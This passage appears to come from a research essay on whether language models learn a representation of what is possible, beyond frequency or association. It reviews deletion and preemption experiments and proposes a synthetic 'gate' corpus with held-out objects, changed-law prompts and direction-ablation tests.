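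The same method could test beliefs about freezers and cakes, with each account predicting that a different deletion matters most. If models rely on frequency, deleting the few sentences about cakes baking in freezers should change their judgments. If they rely on association, deleting ordinary sentences that mention freezers and cakes together should matter more. If they rely on a representation of what makes baking possible, deleting sentences that show that baking needs heat or that freezers remove it should matter most. Researchers would also need to remove the same amount of unrelated text for comparison.

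Finding all the relevant sentences would be difficult, because people convey that ovens are hot in many ways. Misra and Mahowald had an easier task, since they could search for a sequence of word types. They estimated that they might have missed at most 300 phrases. To check how much this could matter, they added 300 phrases with a scrambled word order to the training text, and these hardly helped models learn the scrambled order.

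Deletion experiments also mostly study what helps a model accept something new. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that few of them examine what stops a model from generalizing. This matters because, to represent what is possible, a model must learn that only some of the events it never reads about are impossible.

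Linguists face a similar puzzle in explaining why English speakers say "She gave the library the books" but not "She donated the library the books", although nobody tells them that the second sentence is wrong. One explanation, statistical preemption, is that they keep hearing "donated the books to the library" where the other form would have worked just as well. A rival explanation, entrenchment, is that hearing a verb often in any construction makes people less willing to use it in new ones.

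Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested preemption in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* by training GPT-2 further on 5,000 sentences with altered frequencies. They measured how much more surprising the unusual form was than the usual one, in bits per word. Tripling the frequency of the usual form raised this difference by 0.73 bits, and making the two forms equally common lowered it by 0.43. Tripling the frequency of the unusual form lowered it by only 0.29. The difference hardly changed for verbs whose frequencies they kept balanced.

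This shows that the frequency of one form affects how a model treats its competitor. But Guo and colleagues began with a model that had already learned English, and they acknowledge that further training doesn't reproduce how the model first learned its preferences. The original training text may also explain why the two tripling experiments had such unequal effects. The usual forms were already dominant, so adding more of them reinforced an existing pattern, while adding unusual forms worked against it. An experiment on possibility would have the same weakness if it took a model already trained on web text and trained it on a few more sentences.

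### A corpus about a gate

The following design is a proposal rather than a completed experiment. It trains a model from scratch on simple stories mixed with text about an invented world, in which there is a gate and 120 objects with invented names, such as a dax. Each object is either red or not, and either round or not. An object can open the gate only if it has exactly one of these features:

| | Round | Not round |
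|---|---|---|
| Red | impossible | possible |
| Not red | possible | impossible |

The gate is also stiff, so an object that can open it succeeds in only one attempt out of ten. Opening the gate is therefore improbable for half of the objects and impossible for the other half. With any object, the gate will probably stay shut, so a model can't judge possibility by predicting the most likely outcome.

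Each of the four combinations of features has 30 objects. Of each 30, the text mentions ten often with the gate, ten rarely and ten never. It states the color and shape of every object 100 times, including those it never mentions with the gate.

The passages about the gate are either diary entries, which record what happened, or fairy tales, in which anything can happen. These are the numbers of passages for each object:

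| Object | Diary: gate opens | Diary: gate stays shut | Tale: gate opens | Tale: gate stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, possible | 10 | 90 | 190 | 10 |
| Common, impossible | 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Rare, possible | 1 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Rare, impossible | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Held out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest cues don't show which objects can really open the gate. Every common object opens it in 200 passages and fails in 100, whether or not it really can, and every rare object opens it in 20 and fails in 10. Color doesn't help either, since red objects open the gate in 5% of diary entries, as often as objects of other colors. The same is true of shape.

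The design can't hold out every object that is both red and round, because the remaining objects would then fit two laws equally well, one that requires exactly one of the two features and one that requires at least one. A model that chose the second law would be wrong about the red, round objects, but not because it had reasoned badly. The design therefore holds out individual objects, and the model has seen others with the same features.

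The model also has to learn what a question about possibility means. For half of the common objects and half of the rare ones, the text includes ten copies of a question such as "Could the dax open the gate?" with the correct answer. The tests use only the other objects.

This requires 13,200 passages about the gate, 12,000 descriptions and 400 questions. As a precedent, *LECAT* (2026) trained a GPT-2 model with 68 million parameters from scratch on 2.1 million samples, mostly simple children's stories, with invented facts such as "pezzdens are fast". The 25,600 passages about the gate and its objects would make up about 1.2% of a training set that size. The actual training text should use invented words for "red" and "round", because the stories may already link these words.

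### Changing the law and removing the direction

Two more tests address the parts of the structure account that correct answers alone can't establish. The first puts a new law in the prompt, such as "Only things with both features or neither can open the gate," which reverses the correct answer for every object. A comparison prompt states the original law in nearly the same words: "Only things with exactly one of the two features can open the gate." A model that ignores the stated law will get one of the two answers wrong for every object.

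If the training text describes only one law, it gives the model no evidence that a statement in the prompt can change anything. The text should therefore include other gates, with different features, whose laws vary from passage to passage and are always stated at the start. The model should learn from these passages that a stated law matters, without ever seeing a new law for the original gate.

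The second test looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates possible from impossible events and then removes it. Researchers can compute this direction as the average difference between objects that can and can't open the gate, as for the modal difference vectors. The design gives this step more meaning than usual. Suppose a hidden state contains only two numbers, which are 1 or 0 depending on whether the object is red and whether it is round. The averages are:

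possible: [(1, 0) + (0, 1)] ÷ 2 = (0.5, 0.5)

impossible: [(0, 0) + (1, 1)] ÷ 2 = (0.5, 0.5)

The difference is (0, 0), so there is no direction to find. If the model also computes a third number, which is 1 when the object has exactly one feature, the difference becomes (0, 0, 1). A direction that works on held-out objects therefore shows that the model has combined the two features. Researchers should run the same analysis on an untrained network, which might combine them by accident.

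The fairy tales help to distinguish this direction from one that tracks probability. In diaries, the gate opens 10% of the time for objects that can open it and never for objects that can't. In tales, it opens 95% of the time for objects that can open it in reality and always for objects that can't. A direction that tracked the probability of the word "opened" would therefore rank the objects that can really open the gate above the others in diaries but below them in tales. A direction for what is possible in the real world should rank them above the others in both.

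Researchers would remove the direction and, for comparison, random directions. Each time, they would check the model's answers about the gate, its answers about color and shape, and how well it predicts ordinary stories.

The accounts make different predictions:

| Test | Frequency account | Association account | Structure account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare possible object against common impossible one | the common one seems more possible | no reliable difference | the rare one seems more possible |
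| Held-out possible object against held-out impossible one | no difference | no difference | the possible one seems more possible |
| New law in the prompt | answers stay the same | answers may shift, but don't reverse for all four combinations | answers reverse |
| Removal of the direction | no selective loss | no selective loss | judgments of possibility fail, while fluency and knowledge of the features survive |

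### How each account could fail

Correct answers about the held-out objects would count against the frequency account, since the text never mentions these objects with the gate. The comparison between rare and common objects is weaker evidence. A model that counted only diary entries could get this comparison right, because the rare object has opened the gate once in a diary and the common one never has.

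Correct answers about held-out objects would also rule out an account in which the model associates color and shape with the gate separately. But the model could still have associated the combination of red and not round with an open gate, since there are only four combinations to learn. A law that depended on five features would have 32 combinations, and researchers could leave some of them out of training entirely. The new law in the prompt is a better test, though, because what the model learned about the four combinations supports the old answers.

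If the model's answers consistently reversed under the new law, the association account would have to explain how the model applies a stated rule to features it learned about elsewhere. It could do this only if associations were so flexible that they would be hard to distinguish from the variable in the structure account.

Failure on held-out objects would count against the structure account only if the models could learn the law. A law that depends on two features together is harder to learn than one that depends on a single feature. Researchers should train other models on a corpus in which every red object can open the gate and no other object can. They should also check that the main models have learned the color and shape of each held-out object. If the other models learned the one-feature law, and the main models knew the features but still failed on the two-feature law with plenty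 of data, this would suggest that the main models rely on separate associations.

A mixed result is also plausible. A model might judge the held-out objects correctly but keep the same answers under a new law. It would have learned a general rule about the gate, which frequency cannot explain, but the structure account also requires the model to revise its answers when the premises change, and it would not have done so.

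Removing the direction could also be inconclusive, because the model might store the same information elsewhere. Othello-GPT's many local rules show that this is realistic, so researchers should also remove several directions at once. If removal made the model's answers wrong under the old law but not under the new one, the model might judge familiar cases with a learned variable and apply stated laws by some other procedure.

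A model that passed every test might still place events on a single scale of likelihood. Objects that can open the gate do so in 10% of diary entries, and a model could answer "yes" whenever it estimates that an object with given features has more than, say, a 1% chance of opening it. Researchers could make this explanation less likely by making the gate stiffer, so that these objects opened it only once in a thousand attempts. But at some point a model can't tell from its training text whether an event is extremely rare or impossible unless the text states a law that rules the event in or out.

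Another weakness is that the questions and answers in the training text might teach the model to attach "yes" and "no" to combinations of features, without any general notion of what could happen. One check is whether the model gives "opened" a higher probability in a diary entry about a held-out object that can open the gate than in one about an object that can't. This does not depend on the questions, but it measures probability rather than possibility. A stronger check is to train the model on questions about one gate and only diary entries about another, then ask what could open the second.

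The corpus also contains no inconceivable events. One could add sentences in which a Tuesday opens the gate, but Tuesdays have no color or shape, so the model could reject these sentences just because "Tuesday" never appears with words for those features.

Finally, the invented world is much more orderly than ordinary text, which rarely labels fiction so clearly and never gives every object the same number of descriptions. A model that learned the law of the gate would show that predicting text can produce a representation of possibility under favorable conditions. Researchers could find out whether models trained on the web have such a representation by applying the same tests to models with searchable training data, using events whose mentions they can count.
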